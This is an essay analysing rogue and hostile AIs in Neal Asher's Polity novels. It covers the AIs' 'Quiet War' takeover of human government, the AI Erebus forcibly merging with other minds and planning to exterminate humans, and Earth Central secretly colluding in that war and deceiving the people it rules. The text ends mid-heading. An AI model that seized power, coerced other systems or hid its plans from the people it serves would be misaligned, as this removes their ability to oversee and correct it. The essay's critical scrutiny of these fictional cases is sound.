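# Rogue and hostile AIs in Neal Asher's fiction: Erebus, Penny Royal and the Jain

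## The Polity and Asher's case for rule by AI

Neal Asher, born in Essex in 1961, is an English science fiction writer whose best-known books take place in the Polity, a far-future civilisation of humans and artificial intelligences in which the AIs govern. He began selling stories to small British magazines in 1989, and Macmillan published his first full-length novel, *Gridlinked*, in 2001. SF Encyclopedia's *Asher, Neal* notes his debt to Iain M. Banks, whose Culture novels also depict a society run by benevolent machines.

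Most of the Polity's AIs rule well, or serve those that do. The exceptions drive many of the plots, and they appear mainly in four series. The Agent Cormac books (2001–2008) follow Ian Cormac, an agent of the Polity's security service, and end with Erebus, a Polity AI, making war on its own civilisation. The Transformation trilogy (2015–2017) is about Penny Royal, an AI that commits atrocities and later seems to be atoning for them. Rise of the Jain (2018–2020) returns to Jain technology, a recurring danger in the earlier books. These relics of a vanished alien species give their users great power while taking control of them. A fourth series, Time's Shadow, opened with *Dark Diamond* in April 2025, and Pan Macmillan published its second volume, *Dark Agent*, in May 2026.

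### How the AIs came to rule

Asher gives his fullest summary of the Polity's history in *The Ever Expanding Polity* (2020), a piece he wrote for his publisher and later posted on his blog. In the early years of space travel, national governments, world governments and large corporations compete across the solar system, and all use AIs for their own gain. A scientist named Iverus Skaidon links his mind directly to an AI and invents faster-than-light travel just before the link destroys him. Groups of colonists scatter to other stars. Shortly afterwards the AIs decide that "enough is enough" and take over in a nearly bloodless coup that later generations call the Quiet War.

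The dates are approximate. Asher's *Chronology*, a working list he shared with readers on a forum, puts Skaidon's experiment in 2190 and the takeover somewhere between 2050 and 2250. If the takeover came after the experiment, it happened between 2190 and 2250.

*Brass Man* (2005), the third Cormac novel, gives a more sardonic account, which the February 2026 essay *Quiet War* quotes at length. In this account, "war" is too dramatic a word for "a slow usurpation of human political and military power". People had long despised their human leaders, and they soon saw that the AIs were better at running everything. After that, hardly anyone could start a revolution, because the population was too comfortable and well off to want one.

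That passage combines two explanations that should be kept separate. The first is that the AIs did the job better and people noticed. The second is that people were comfortable, which would also keep them quiet under a mediocre ruler, or a bad one who kept the shops full. Asher describes a public that acquiesced to the AIs rather than voting for them, partly because it fairly judged them competent. That difference matters if the AIs ever stop governing well.

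The result is a society without material shortage, where medicine has cured all human ills and people can live indefinitely. The AI Earth Central heads the government, with a hierarchy of other AIs below it. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Brass Man*, humans have considerable freedom, and the AIs make all the important decisions. Separatists, who want their worlds to secede from the Polity and its ruling AIs, turn to terrorism, and Cormac spends much of his career fighting them.

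How benevolent AI rule seems depends partly on which part of the Polity a reader looks at. In an interview for WIRED's *The Polity is libertarian space opera done right* (2018), Asher called the interior "pretty much utopian" and said he sets his stories at the edges because stories need conflict. Readers therefore see little of the good government and mostly follow agents, criminals and damaged machines on the frontier. A reader's review of one of the novels, *The Technician* (2025), says the AIs rule "more or less benignly" but concedes that "more or less" is an important qualification, since some of the AIs are quite bad.

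Many of the rogue AIs date from the prador war, which Asher's chronology places between 2310 and 2350. The prador, giant crab-like aliens who cannot tolerate other species, attacked a Polity that had few warships, and billions died as it retreated. Unlike the prador, the Polity was willing to use AI. It built immense factory stations that produced ships faster than the enemy could destroy them, along with AI minds to fight in them. The war ended in an uneasy truce, with a lawless belt of ruined worlds called the Graveyard between the two sides. The Polity was left with many intelligent weapons that it had built for the war.

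The war also strained the Polity's principles. Letson (2023), in *Russell Letson Reviews War Bodies by Neal Asher*, finds the tension between ideals and necessities easy to see in *War Bodies*, a novel about the recapture of a human world late in the conflict. The young man who wins that campaign becomes more than human in the process.

### The argument for AI rule

Asher put his case for government by AI most directly in 2017, in an exchange that he later posted as *Interview for Ali Mirenayat* (2020). The interviewer had asked about utopianism. Asher replied that the Polity's rulers are benevolent AIs, free of the drives that push human politicians to chase power and money, a chase he put down to "an evolutionary imperative". Laid out in steps, the reasoning goes like this:

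1. Human politicians scramble for power and money.
2. They do so because evolution gave them the drive.
3. AIs did not evolve, so they lack that drive.
4. AIs can therefore govern benevolently.

Asher says that AIs lack the drive. He does not say why, but the obvious reading is that they lack it because they did not evolve. He was describing an invented society in a single sentence, in an interview he found "a tad terse", so it would be unfair to treat this as a finished theory of government. He had also been writing about this world for decades when he offered this argument to explain it. In *Building the Polity*, Asher (2017) recalls that his early short stories already featured a mysterious man who worked for the AIs running human civilisation.

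Rule by AI does fit Asher's politics. In *SFX Interview*, from around the release of *Dark Intelligence* in 2015, he compared both main British parties to Orwell's pigs and complained that salaries, pensions and privilege had cut career politicians off from reality. He called himself a libertarian in the classical liberal sense, wanting as much liberty as possible and as little government as necessary. His wish for all-powerful rulers is easier to reconcile with libertarianism if the trouble with government is the appetite of the people in it, because a ruler with no appetite would have little reason to meddle. That is consistent with WIRED's description of the Polity as a place that has abolished all paternalistic laws and lets the free market reign.

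The argument is weakest in the move from the third step to the fourth, because removing one bad motive does not guarantee a good one. An AI with no greed might still be indifferent to people or despise them. It might also want power as a means to some other end, and pursue it as hard as any politician. This already happened in the Quiet War, when AIs with no evolved hunger for power took all of it because they had seen enough of how humans used it. Asher presents that motive as benign, and perhaps it was, but nothing in the argument guarantees that the next one will be.

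Drives can come from engineering and experience as well as evolution. The war factories built minds for combat. In *The Ever Expanding Polity* Asher writes that some of the drones and warships developed contempt for humanity, and he calls these machines "disenfranchised". Resentment at losing one's place is about as familiar a political motive as greed, and these minds have it without having evolved.

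Asher could reasonably reply that his claim is comparative. In the *Brass Man* passage, the AIs run things better than human leaders did, and a system can improve on its predecessor and still occasionally fail badly, so one mad warship doesn't refute the claim. But the comparison has to include how large the failures are and how hard they are to undo, as well as how many there are. The essay *Quiet War* quotes a 2018 warning from Elon Musk that an evil human dictator will at least die one day, whereas an AI dictator would live forever. The Polity's citizens have no obvious way to remove Earth Central if it goes bad.

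The hostile AIs in the novels test this dispute, and the cause of each one's hostility matters most. If an AI turns on people because alien technology has taken hold of it, or because someone gave it monstrous orders, Asher can say that AIs govern well when left alone and that the fault came from outside. An AI that becomes hostile through its own reasoning or grievances is much more awkward for him, because it would mean that minds without the politicians' drive can still become as bad as the politicians, or worse.

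### What Asher has said about real AI

Outside the fiction, Asher has said fairly little about where AI is heading, and he does not predict a Quiet War. In *Death Ray Magazine Interview*, an undated conversation with a British magazine, he expected that people would develop artificial intelligence and still be arguing about what it was. He also expected people to wire hardware into their heads for extra memory and processing power. He thought humans and machines were perhaps likelier to become almost indistinguishable than machines were to take over. The novels also include people who merge with machines. Orlandine, a central figure in the Jain books, is a haiman, Asher's term for a human joined to an AI.

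Asher's nearer worry is human government. In *All About A.I., Sprawling Future Histories, and Dino-Men*, Barnes & Noble asked him which of his characters' ordeals scared him most. He answered that most were unlikely in his lifetime, but that technology that could utterly control a population, in the hands of an authoritarian state, was "closer to home". That is the subject of his Owner trilogy, a near-future dystopia set outside the Polity sequence. He called the Polity books a lot more optimistic. The two settings suggest that he fears powerful technology most when people like today's politicians control it.

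Asher has also warned readers against treating any of this as prophecy. In the 2017 interview he granted that his fiction raises real questions, including how people will deal with AI, but added, "I am no prophet," and said his first aim was to entertain. He told Death Ray that he would drop an accurate picture of humans and machines if it turned out to be boring. To WIRED he denied having any message: "I just wrote it as I saw it." These disclaimers are believable from a writer who says he built the Polity without much of a plan. His argument about politicians is no less interesting for them, but they are a reason to judge it more by what happens in the books, where he has worked it through at length, than by brief remarks in interviews.

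All of these remarks predate the chatbots and AI agents that have come into wide use since late 2022. The posts Asher listed as recent on his website, dated April 2023 to July 2026, have titles about diet, supplements, reading and new books, not AI. His stated views on AI are best read as those he held in 2018 and earlier.

*Quiet War* goes further than Asher does, arguing that a quiet war has already begun in the real world, as institutions hand decisions about hiring, finance and the news to automated systems and people grow used to deferring to them. The essay borrows the comfortable population from *Brass Man* but leaves out the benevolent rulers, so people lose power without any AI having decided to seize it. In Asher's books, AIs with purposes of their own decide to take over, which is why their character matters so much.

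### Rogue, hostile and corrupted

Asher, his publisher and his reviewers describe AIs that go wrong as "rogue", "renegade", "dark" or "black". These terms overlap and tend to mix up three different facts about an AI.

A *rogue* AI has left the Polity's rule or defied it. The word describes the AI's standing with the authorities, so an AI that only leaves and stops communicating can count as rogue. A *hostile* AI attacks others or means to. A *corrupted* AI has a mind that has been damaged or altered, for example by trauma or alien technology. The novels use "black AI" for a rogue that the Polity considers corrupted and dangerous. Penny Royal is the main example, and Asher called it a "blacklist AI" in the SFX interview.

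Penny Royal also shows why an AI's corruption, its independence from the Polity and its hostility should be considered separately. According to Asher's summary, orders that no soldier should have to obey drove it insane, so it counts as corrupted, and it has lived outside Polity control ever since. The puzzle of the whole trilogy is whether it remains hostile. Asher said in *Interview for Angelica Jones* in 2013 that it might be the most dangerous AI in existence, but Publishers Weekly's review of *War Factory* describes it as trying, or appearing to try, to prevent a new war between the Polity and the prador. The publisher's synopsis of *Infinity Engine* describes the Brockle, the AI that hunts Penny Royal, as a criminal that has escaped its confinement.

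An AI can also be hostile without rebelling. A war drone may despise humans for a century without breaking a law or hurting anyone. Asher's summary of the Cormac books treats such contempt as especially dangerous once Jain technology is within reach, because the technology supplies the power to act on it. Erebus combines rebellion, hostility and Jain technology. In *An introduction to Neal Asher's Polity Universe books*, Asher describes the enemy in *Line War* as a renegade AI that has merged with Jain technology and grown more powerful. That description leaves open how far the AI, rather than the Jain technology, is responsible for the war.

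## Jain technology: a trap for intelligent users

Erebus gained its great power from technology that the Jain, an alien species, left behind when they vanished about five million years before the novels begin. The technology has ruined other civilisations since. Healey, in *Polity Agent by Neal Asher*, describes it as a lethal nanotechnology (machinery that works at the scale of molecules) whose purpose is to destroy civilisations. It usually does so through someone clever who picks it up and uses it.

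### How the trap works

Dormant Jain technology takes the form of a Jain node, a small egg-shaped object that becomes active when an intelligent organic being touches it. According to *The Polity*, a fan-written summary on TV Tropes, the Jain designed the technology to respond to advanced beings that also show arrogance. It is unclear how a node would detect arrogance, and a fan summary is weaker evidence than the novels. But a node may not need to detect it, because anyone who knows what a node is and picks it up anyway probably thinks they can handle it.

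AIs have some protection because Jain technology needs a living user. According to the same summary, even Erebus needed humans to make its first basic connection with it. That protection ends once a node is active, since the technology can then kill AIs and take over Polity dreadnoughts.

An active node grows into its user and nearby machinery. The abilities it gives seem close to magic, although *Russell Letson Reviews The Soldier by Neal Asher* points out that Asher always insists on a material explanation. According to *Russell Letson Reviews The Human by Neal Asher*, the technology attracts the curious and the ambitious with powers that "eventually subvert and destroy the wielder". The user's own plans do much of the damage along the way. TV Tropes describes the host's empire-building as how the Jain intended to cause extinction, so a conqueror with a node could believe for a long time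 that the conquest was his own idea.

A host who expands carries the technology to new ships and worlds. Healey compares how it breeds to a cross between a biological virus and a computer virus. Someone can also hand out nodes deliberately, as the Legate, Erebus's envoy, does in the Cormac books. The technology could also spread naturally from a disc of debris around a star, which contains huge quantities of it. *Neal Asher on the origins of The Soldier* includes an extract in which an alien called Dragon warns that the star will one day ignite and blow "a sandstorm of Jain nodes across the Polity". Killing a host does not reliably end an outbreak, because a single active molecule can start the growth again.

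### From *The Engineer* to Skellor

Asher's long-standing interest in fungi shows in his fiction. In a 2004 Czech interview, which he posted on his blog, he said that his first story about a "nanomycelium", a fungus-like growth of tiny machines, appeared in a magazine in 1992. He dated Jain technology to his 1998 collection *The Engineer*, which SF Encyclopedia dates to 1999. Probably few people read the book at the time, because its small publisher disappeared almost immediately, according to SFFWorld's *The Engineer Reconditioned by Neal Asher*.

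According to a reader's review of the reissue, *The Engineer Reconditioned* (2011), the title novella follows the crew of a science vessel who find a metal sphere drifting in space and thaw out a small creature. The creature at once starts building things from whatever surrounds it, and its creations become complex enough to imitate a small human. Outlaws hear of the discovery and try to destroy it before the Polity can turn it into a weapon.

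The creature already builds things in that story, but in this outline the danger comes from who might own it. In the later books, the technology corrupts whoever owns it. Letson is unsure whether Asher had worked out what Jain technology was when he introduced it in the early novels, and the change of emphasis makes that doubt reasonable.

The full trap appears in *The Line of Polity* (2003), where Skellor, a brilliant biophysicist on the Separatist side, reactivates a Jain relic. Kara.Reviews' *Review of The Line of Polity* describes how he absorbs the technology to gain new abilities and soon merges with a Polity ship he has subverted. He eventually recognises the danger in the technology's "insatiable need for growth", but this does not save him.

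The same review explains how Skellor loses control. As his power increases, each next step looks more obvious, so he makes decisions almost automatically and fixes on a single outcome. If the technology can leave him with only one option that seems worth taking, it doesn't need to override his will. Cormac has no such power, no augmentation and no sleep, and has to invent a new plan each time the last one fails.

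Cormac wins by exploiting Skellor's desire for revenge. Kara.Reviews suggests that the trick would have failed if Skellor had become fully alien, since he might no longer have felt that desire. His remaining humanity made him beatable but no less dangerous to others. The review also describes a smaller version of the same corruption in the ruler of Masada, the planet where much of the novel is set. He can send commands directly to his soldiers' implants, and the thrill of doing so leads him to imagine his whole regime as a single mind, his own. His equipment is far less advanced than Skellor's, which suggests that people already had the desire for this kind of control.

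### The technology, the species and the survivors

"Jain" can refer to the technology, the species that made it, or individual relics of that species that wake up and fight. Whether the term "rogue AI" makes sense depends on which meaning applies.

Jain technology has the weakest claim to be AI. In *Russell Letson Reviews The Warship by Neal Asher*, it seems to be working weaponry left over from wars that wiped out whole species. Letson's review of *The Soldier* calls it "disease-like", a useful comparison because a disease can exploit its host in elaborate ways without having a mind. The comparison is imperfect, though. According to TV Tropes, a few molecules of Jain technology can store a personality, so a fragment might carry somebody's mind even if the technology has none of its own.

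The Jain themselves were living creatures. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Human*, the last book in the Rise of the Jain trilogy, quotes a description of their xenophobia and hostility as "implicit in their biology". Letson quotes another passage that calls them "not a society, not a polity, not a kingdom, but a perpetual war". This fits Asher's politics well. He blames evolution for the human politician's pursuit of power, and the Jain are a species whose evolved aggression never met any limit. If they support any part of his argument, it is that such creatures should be kept out of government.

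The survivors come closer to what most people mean by a hostile AI. The Jain built the super-soldier of the first volume for war, and once active it has its own agenda. The warship that follows it breaks out of a prison five million years old and resumes an ancient hunt. Neither is a rogue in the Polity's sense, because neither ever lived under its rule. The term applies to Polity AIs that take up Jain technology, as Erebus does.

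### The plot of Rise of the Jain

The trilogy's central character is Orlandine, a haiman who by the end of the Cormac books has conquered a Jain node and used its technology in her own body. Asher says he returned to her partly because she was "a bit of a loose end". After helping to destroy a great threat to the Polity, she was left adrift in space and froze herself to survive. Dragon, a sphere of living technology fifty miles across, finds her two hundred years later and proposes that she spend the rest of her existence wiping out Jain technology, and she accepts at once.

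In *The Soldier* (2018), Orlandine guards the disc of debris with a swarm of weapons platforms and war drones. Her official task is to keep Jain technology in and thieves out, but she is secretly working on a much larger and riskier plan to get rid of it. Her enemies want to wake the soldier and use it against her defences. One of them is the former Legate, now called Angel, who has taken mental control of another character's wife. An entity inside him drives him to look for a Jain artefact. Orlandine eventually destroys the soldier, according to the Publishers Weekly review of *The Warship* (2019).

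Meanwhile Pragus, the AI in charge of one of her platforms, gets bored and revives an ancient life form, which subverts it. The creature is the Client, the last of her species and an old enemy of the Jain. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Soldier* (2018) describes her taking over a platform and disappearing on a mission of her own. Pragus is not using Jain technology, but it makes much the same mistake as people who do. It wakes something old and powerful out of curiosity and assumes that it will stay in control itself. Pragus also complicates Asher's case for AI rule, because it apparently has no interest in money or political power, yet its boredom still puts a heavily armed platform in someone else's hands.

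The second volume introduces the Clade, a swarm AI. In *Interview for Ali Mirenayat*, Asher described a hive mind as one spread over many units, each able to think a little for itself, while the drive belongs to the whole. Orlandine has spread her own mind over several sites, and the Clade destroys some of them. The Polity and the prador both send fleets in alarm. On the nearby world of Jaskor, where Orlandine has her headquarters, the Clade's units then fight Trike, a man whom an alien virus has made monstrous and almost impossible to kill.

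Who directs the Clade is less clear. Letson groups it with AIs and drones that have escaped their original purposes or been subverted, and have "gone rogue or mad or at least free-agent". He adds that some of these characters are other beings' tools and others follow strange logics of their own, but he does not say which description fits the Clade. Publishers Weekly names no master for it either. The Clade is plainly hostile, but these sources do not establish whether the attack on Orlandine was entirely its own idea.

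*The Human* (2020) opens with the arrival of a Jain warship a thousand miles long, which is hunting the Client and will destroy anything in its way. Swarms of Jain technology also break out of the disc and threaten to overwhelm Orlandine's forces. The Polity and the prador, enemies for centuries, have to fight alongside her, and Earth Central eventually joins them. Orlandine also needs the Client's knowledge, so the defenders now depend heavily on the creature that Pragus carelessly revived.

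Letson reads the trilogy as a "parable of temptation". In his view, the real struggle is with the recurring temptation of Jain technology, a "poisoned chalice" of knowledge and power that turns transcendence into self-destruction. He also finds the last volume too long, with more blow-by-blow detail about battles and gadgets than the story needs, though he admits that some readers enjoy this and that he tore through the book himself. Years earlier, Healey similarly complained that *Polity Agent* had too much hardware and too little society.

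The parable fits the technology better than it fits the warship, which tempts nobody and just has to be stopped. Stopping it does create a temptation, because Trike and his companion Cog have to decide how much alien technology they will accept to win. Orlandine is under the most pressure to accept more.

### The Atheter and Orlandine

The Atheter, an alien race native to Masada, found the most drastic answer to the trap long before the Polity existed. *The Technician* explains that Jain technology infected them, and they fought one civil war after another, which made them resemble the Jain. About two million years ago they ended the wars by removing their own higher intelligence. Their descendants are the gabbleducks, large, simple-minded animals that babble human words without meaning.

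The Atheter built a mechanism to strip out their own intelligence and make sure it never returned. Hooders, predators that the Atheter had engineered as war machines, eat dead gabbleducks so thoroughly that nothing remains. The mechanism still works, and it attacked Penny Royal when the AI tried to load an Atheter mind into a gabbleduck.

Giving up their intelligence made sense as a defence for the Atheter, because the trap needs an intelligent user. But they gave up everything that the defence was meant to protect, and they left the arrangement to a machine that they could no longer correct. It also did not hold completely, since Asher describes the Weaver, a gabbleduck in the later books, as the only sentient Atheter.

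Orlandine, by contrast, keeps taking on more. She succeeds, at least at first, in carrying a node's technology in her body without becoming another Skellor, though Letson calls it only "theoretically" tamed. To defend Jaskor, she adds to her mind and body until her original human outlook is a tiny, almost forgotten part of her. She takes complete control of Jaskor and turns it into a weapon, which Publishers Weekly says raises philosophical questions. The publisher's synopsis on Asher's blog asks whether she could become what she has vowed to destroy.

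That could happen without the technology ever defeating Orlandine. She has a good reason for every addition, because the enemy is real and she needs the power. Skellor wanted revenge and Orlandine wants to protect people, yet both keep finding that the sensible next step is to grow. A good motive may make this harder to resist, since refusing more power would mean leaving a planet undefended.

### Does greater intelligence help?

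TV Tropes calls the Polity's AIs the most intelligent beings in existence because they treat Jain technology as a weapon and keep their distance. This is nearly circular, since it uses their caution as evidence of intelligence and then explains the caution by that intelligence. If intelligence means the ability to understand and build things, it has protected users poorly. Skellor was brilliant, and the Atheter could engineer their own minds. The Makers, an alien civilisation, were advanced enough to create Dragon, but in Pan Macmillan's synopsis of *Polity Agent*, refugees from eight hundred years in the future report that Jain technology has destroyed that civilisation. Such ability gives users more reason to think they can manage the technology, and gives the technology more to use once it takes hold.

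The novels probably make the AIs' record with Jain technology look worse than it is. An AI that finds a node, reports it and goes back to work makes a poor story, so readers mostly meet the ones that fail. The Polity's survival should also count in the AIs' favour, although Dragon rightly complains that "the evil keeps escaping its box". The Polity's AIs have neither mastered Jain technology nor died from it, the two outcomes Orlandine considers possible when she wakes after two hundred years. They quarantined the infected areas within the Polity, sterilised some of them and put a guard on the disc.

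## Erebus: a Polity AI that makes war on the Polity

Erebus took up Jain technology, which most Polity AIs keep well away from. The war that followed fills the last two Cormac novels, *Polity Agent* (2006) and *Line War* (2008). *Line War* (Asher, 2008) identifies Erebus as the rogue AI that once controlled the dreadnought *Trafalgar*, which deserted the Polity after the war with the prador. *Line War by Neal Asher* (Liviu, 2008) dates the events of the Cormac books to 2432–2444, so the ship had probably been gone for at least eighty years when it returned to attack.

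*Trafalgar* took other AIs with it when it left, "many volunteers, and some who weren't", according to a reader's review on LibraryThing's *Line War* page. It merged with them and with Jain technology, and renamed itself Erebus. Healey (2008), in *Line War by Neal Asher*, calls the others "subjugated AIs". TV Tropes is inconsistent about whether they were partners or slaves.

### Leaving the Polity and absorbing other minds

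The Polity generally allows its members to leave. A passage from *The Line of Polity*, quoted on Goodreads, describes a frontier where worlds "were subsumed by or seceded from the Polity". The invented history that opens *Line War* mentions a steady emigration of humans and AIs beyond the border, "searching for something new or fleeing something old". *Trafalgar*'s departure was more serious because it was a warship and took its weapons with it. Even so, if Erebus had kept going, the Polity would have lost only some ships, whose fate would have remained a mystery.

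Absorbing other minds is much worse than seceding, because the AIs that Erebus has absorbed, even those that volunteered, cannot change their minds later. Liviu mentions "rebellious ghosts" inside the merged mind, so at least some of them did not want to be there.

Erebus then set out to do the same to everyone else. In Liviu's account, it wants to become the god of this part of the galaxy. It plans to take control of the remaining AIs, then use specially made viruses to kill off humans, whom it regards as pests.

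### How much of this is Erebus?

Tucker (2009), reviewing *Line War*, calls Erebus "rather demented" and "fully in the clutches" of Jain technology. According to TV Tropes, Erebus itself thinks the technology corrupts only organic beings and has improved Erebus and the AIs merged with it. This belief is weak evidence that Erebus is uncorrupted, since a corrupted mind would probably believe the same thing, and TV Tropes lists delusions of godhood as the main symptom of using Jain technology.

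If the LibraryThing reader is right, *Trafalgar* already had unwilling AIs with it when it left. It then needed humans to make its first connection with Jain technology, and one of them is still trapped inside its mind, working against it. Unless they all volunteered, Erebus was using people as components before the technology had any hold on it, so the technology can hardly have caused what Erebus did to get it.

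An AI can share Erebus's low opinion of people without trying to exterminate them. The attack ship *King of Hearts* betrayed the Polity, and in *Polity Agent* it follows the trail of the fleet that left after the prador war and finds out what became of it. By *Line War* it is carrying Cormac on missions against Erebus, although Liviu notes that it still despises humans.

Erebus was probably already contemptuous and willing to use others, and Jain technology gave it the means to act and made it more ambitious. On this reading, Erebus bears much of the blame.

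### The war

Erebus first harms the Polity through other people. In *Polity Agent*, its envoy, the Legate, hands out Jain nodes inside the Polity. *Neal Asher – Polity Agent* (Markus, 2012) describes how the Legate throws one to Thellant N'komo, a Separatist leader, so that he will touch it when he catches it. The technology takes him over and breaks out on his planet, Coloron.

Erebus gives Orlandine her Jain node more politely, but giving it to her turns out to be one of its worst decisions. She is an overseer on a million-year project to build a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy, and she has the skill to study a node without letting it take her over. She commits murder for it and flees.

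A huge space battle fills the last two chapters of *Polity Agent*, according to a reader on the book's Goodreads page, and it ends with worse clearly to come. Markus (2013), in *Neal Asher – Line War*, reports that many of Cormac's companions are dead by the start of the next book. The Polity is massing its forces, but several observers think this is too little, too late.

*Line War* opens on Klurhammon, a farming world of two million people. One of Erebus's "wormships", a three-mile ball of writhing segments, arrives and destroys a cargo ship. With seconds left, the AI that governs the planet reports the attack to Earth Central, which tells it to get out. The AI could fire itself into space, but it points out that its world was supposed to be "of no tactical importance" and says it will stay and do what it can for the inhabitants. It fires its few weapons and warns people to run and hide.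 Then a beam from the wormship destroys it and kills fifty thousand people in the city around it.

Rod-shaped machines come down next and melt into the rubble. They put out tentacles, one of which takes over a blind, badly burned woman and sends her to club other survivors to death. Meanwhile, a hostile program tries to take over Cherub Egengy, a haiman watching from a rock face outside the city. It would have left him completely obedient, but he shuts it out just in time. Erebus treats these people as equipment, much as it treated the AIs in its fleet.

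An android lands, collects the information the tentacles have gathered and flies off to look for something. Egengy concludes that the attackers came for information and that the killing is almost incidental. Pan Macmillan's synopsis of *Line War* says Erebus kills millions there, which would be nearly everyone, given Asher's population figure.

The Polity doesn't understand the purpose of this attack or the ones that follow. Jerusalem, the giant warship AI that runs the war effort, recruits Azroc, an android with a conscience, to help predict the next one. The attacks are feints to distract the Polity's forces and clear a path to Earth, and Erebus then moves against the centre of the Polity.

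Erebus's victims and former tools do much to defeat it. Orlandine wants revenge and talks a group of old war drones into helping her. Mr Crane, a brass android who kills with his hands, also wants revenge, because Erebus killed people in his care on the planet Cull. According to a reader on Goodreads, Fiddler Randal, a voice inside Erebus's mind, recruits them both. Randal also sabotages Erebus during its major battles, and Orlandine helps to destroy it.

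Accounts differ on what Randal is. Healey calls him a subversive computer virus. TV Tropes doesn't name him, but its description of the human survivor inside Erebus fits him. Another Goodreads reader says a sentence about 120 pages from the end of the novel reveals him as Erebus's conscience, and gave up on the book there.

These descriptions are compatible if a human mind, stored as code, has come to act as Erebus's conscience. But if Randal is only a trapped human, the one decent voice in Erebus came from outside, whereas if he is also part of Erebus, then Erebus knew its actions were wrong and went ahead anyway.

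### Earth Central's part

Cormac spends much of *Line War* finding clues that point to his employer. According to a reader's synopsis on LibraryThing, Earth Central had colluded with Erebus since Erebus first found Jain nodes, on the grounds that humanity was stagnating. Tucker similarly describes Earth Central and Jerusalem manipulating events around Erebus, "either together or separately". Jerusalem's puzzlement over the attacks may have been partly an act.

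Collusion could mean several things here. In the synopsis, Erebus finds the nodes, while Tucker writes that it "was given" the technology, without saying by whom. Earth Central may have found out and kept quiet, letting an enemy grow, or it may have created that enemy by supplying the technology. Either way, the conversation about Klurhammon is much uglier on a second reading, because Earth Central was telling the planet's governor to flee from something it had helped bring about.

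Earth Central had deceived people on a smaller scale before. Horace Blegg, a legendary immortal supposedly alive since the Second World War, learns that he is Earth Central's avatar. According to TV Tropes, he exists to give the AI a ground-level view.

Stagnation alone doesn't justify a war, so Earth Central's argument needs some further steps. It probably goes something like this, with an obvious objection at each stage:

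1. Humanity is stagnating. This is doubtful, since people in these novels are joining themselves to AIs and building a Dyson sphere. The people of Klurhammon did live quietly, but they liked it. If humans elsewhere have grown idle, the AIs bear some responsibility, because they took over all the important decisions.

2. Stagnation will destroy humanity in the end. Jon Courtenay Grimwood, in GamesRadar+'s *BOOK REVIEW Line War*, finds a version of this worry in the novel, which he thinks asks whether a civilisation that fights against becoming something else destroys itself anyway. But he also counts four alien civilisations that Jain technology has destroyed. The Makers, at least, fell because they thought they understood it and put it to use. They could have done with more stagnation.

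3. A war with a powerful enemy would shake people out of it. The prador war did force the Polity to build and invent at tremendous speed. It also left behind the embittered warships that became Erebus, which is a poor advertisement for trying it again.

4. The benefits will outweigh the deaths. One Goodreads reader sees the novel asking how "the greatest good for the greatest number" works when it means sacrificing a couple of solar systems. The calculation depends on keeping the war to the right size, and Erebus got a clear path to Earth. A treatment for stagnation that might exterminate the patient would need an extraordinary payoff.

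5. Earth Central may decide this in secret, for everyone. Keeping the plan secret suggests it expected people to say no. The AIs had overruled Klurhammon's inhabitants before, when they installed a runcible, a gate for instant travel between worlds. Asher writes there, "It was not their decision to make." The gate made exports more profitable and the objections died away. Deciding who should die in a war is a very different matter, but Earth Central brings the same assumption to it.

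The argument fails most badly at the fourth step, even for someone willing to sacrifice lives for progress, because Earth Central was risking the survival of the civilisation it wanted to improve.

### What Cormac does about it

Cormac kills Earth Central. One of its subminds, a subordinate AI, takes over, knowing that he can come back if it ever does anything similar.

The threat is credible because Cormac can step through underspace, the medium starships use to travel faster than light. No human should be able to do this. He first did it to escape Skellor, but later failed when Erebus's machines were chasing him, and he hides the ability from the AIs he works for. Early in *Line War*, he can feel a dreadnought arriving half a light year away.

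This partly solves the problem of how to remove Earth Central if it goes bad, though ordinary citizens still can't do it. According to TV Tropes, only a few ruling AIs can vote in the Polity, and only when Earth Central lets them. The new ruler is a piece of the old one, and the only check on it is Cormac, whom nobody elected and nobody can dismiss. A LibraryThing reviewer loves the idea of him as a bogeyman because "somebody needs to watch over EC". That's fair, but the arrangement depends entirely on Cormac staying alive and sensible.

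In *Dark Diamond* (2025), published seventeen years after *Line War*, he is no longer an agent but still acts as a kind of watchdog over the Polity's benevolent AI rulers. When the AIs notice disturbances in time coming from an object that Penny Royal left behind, he puts together a team, partly to make sure the AIs don't abuse the situation.

### Can an AI want power?

Asher's case for AI rule depends on AIs lacking the hunger for power that evolution gave human politicians. Erebus wants to be a god, so at least one AI acquired that hunger without evolving it. Jain technology can explain some of this, but not what Erebus did before acquiring it.

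Earth Central is harder to explain away, because none of these accounts suggests that Jain technology had corrupted it or that it wanted money or more power. It already ran everything, and it seems to have wanted humanity as a whole to flourish while caring very little about the particular humans who would have to die for that. Asher's argument does not account for this kind of ruler, which might be more dangerous than greedy politicians, who generally need their subjects alive.

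The best reply is that human government is still worse. TV Tropes says only two planets have resigned from the Polity, and both ended up under human control. One became a theocracy, used an antimatter weapon on a Polity city and was wiped out in return. The other came back eighty years later as a world of tribal primitives. Asher chose those outcomes, so they are better evidence of his opinion of human government than of its merits.

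Klurhammon's AI is better evidence for his side. It could have escaped, and had permission to, but it died trying to help people who had never wanted it there. Even *King of Hearts* ends up fighting for a species it despises. If most of the Polity's AIs are like these two, people may well be better off under them than under human politicians, even after Erebus. But Earth Central's example matters more, because it governed the whole Polity, while Klurhammon's AI governed one small farming world.

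## Penny Royal: atrocity under orders, and atonement

Like Erebus, Penny Royal was the mind of a Polity warship during the war with the prador, and it also left the Polity and did terrible things. But Asher explains Penny Royal's fall without Jain technology and lets it try to make amends. The Transformation trilogy (*Dark Intelligence*, *War Factory* and *Infinity Engine*) is about that attempt.

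### From mad scientist to main character

Asher told Barnes & Noble that Penny Royal was a throwaway character in "Alien Archaeology", a story in *Asimov's* magazine. It was the mad scientist people went to for high-tech work. In *The Technician* it became "enigmatic and dangerous", and readers liked it enough that he gave it a trilogy, much as he had built *Brass Man* around the android Mr Crane.

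In 2013 Asher compared Penny Royal's body to a giant black sea urchin. He also drew on his reading about swarm robots and distributed intelligence to create the character. Like the Clade, Penny Royal can break up into a shoal of pieces and remain one AI. Its spines matter to the plot, because one ends up with the man hunting it.

Asher wrote the three books together. In SFFWorld's *Neal Asher Interview*, from 2015, he said this let him go back and change the first book to suit the third. That must have helped with a story in which an AI has arranged nearly everything in advance. Penny Royal steers everyone it meets along a planned path, but Asher said in the same interview that he never plans a story's route and does not push his characters along "some predetermined course".

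### Panarchia, told twice

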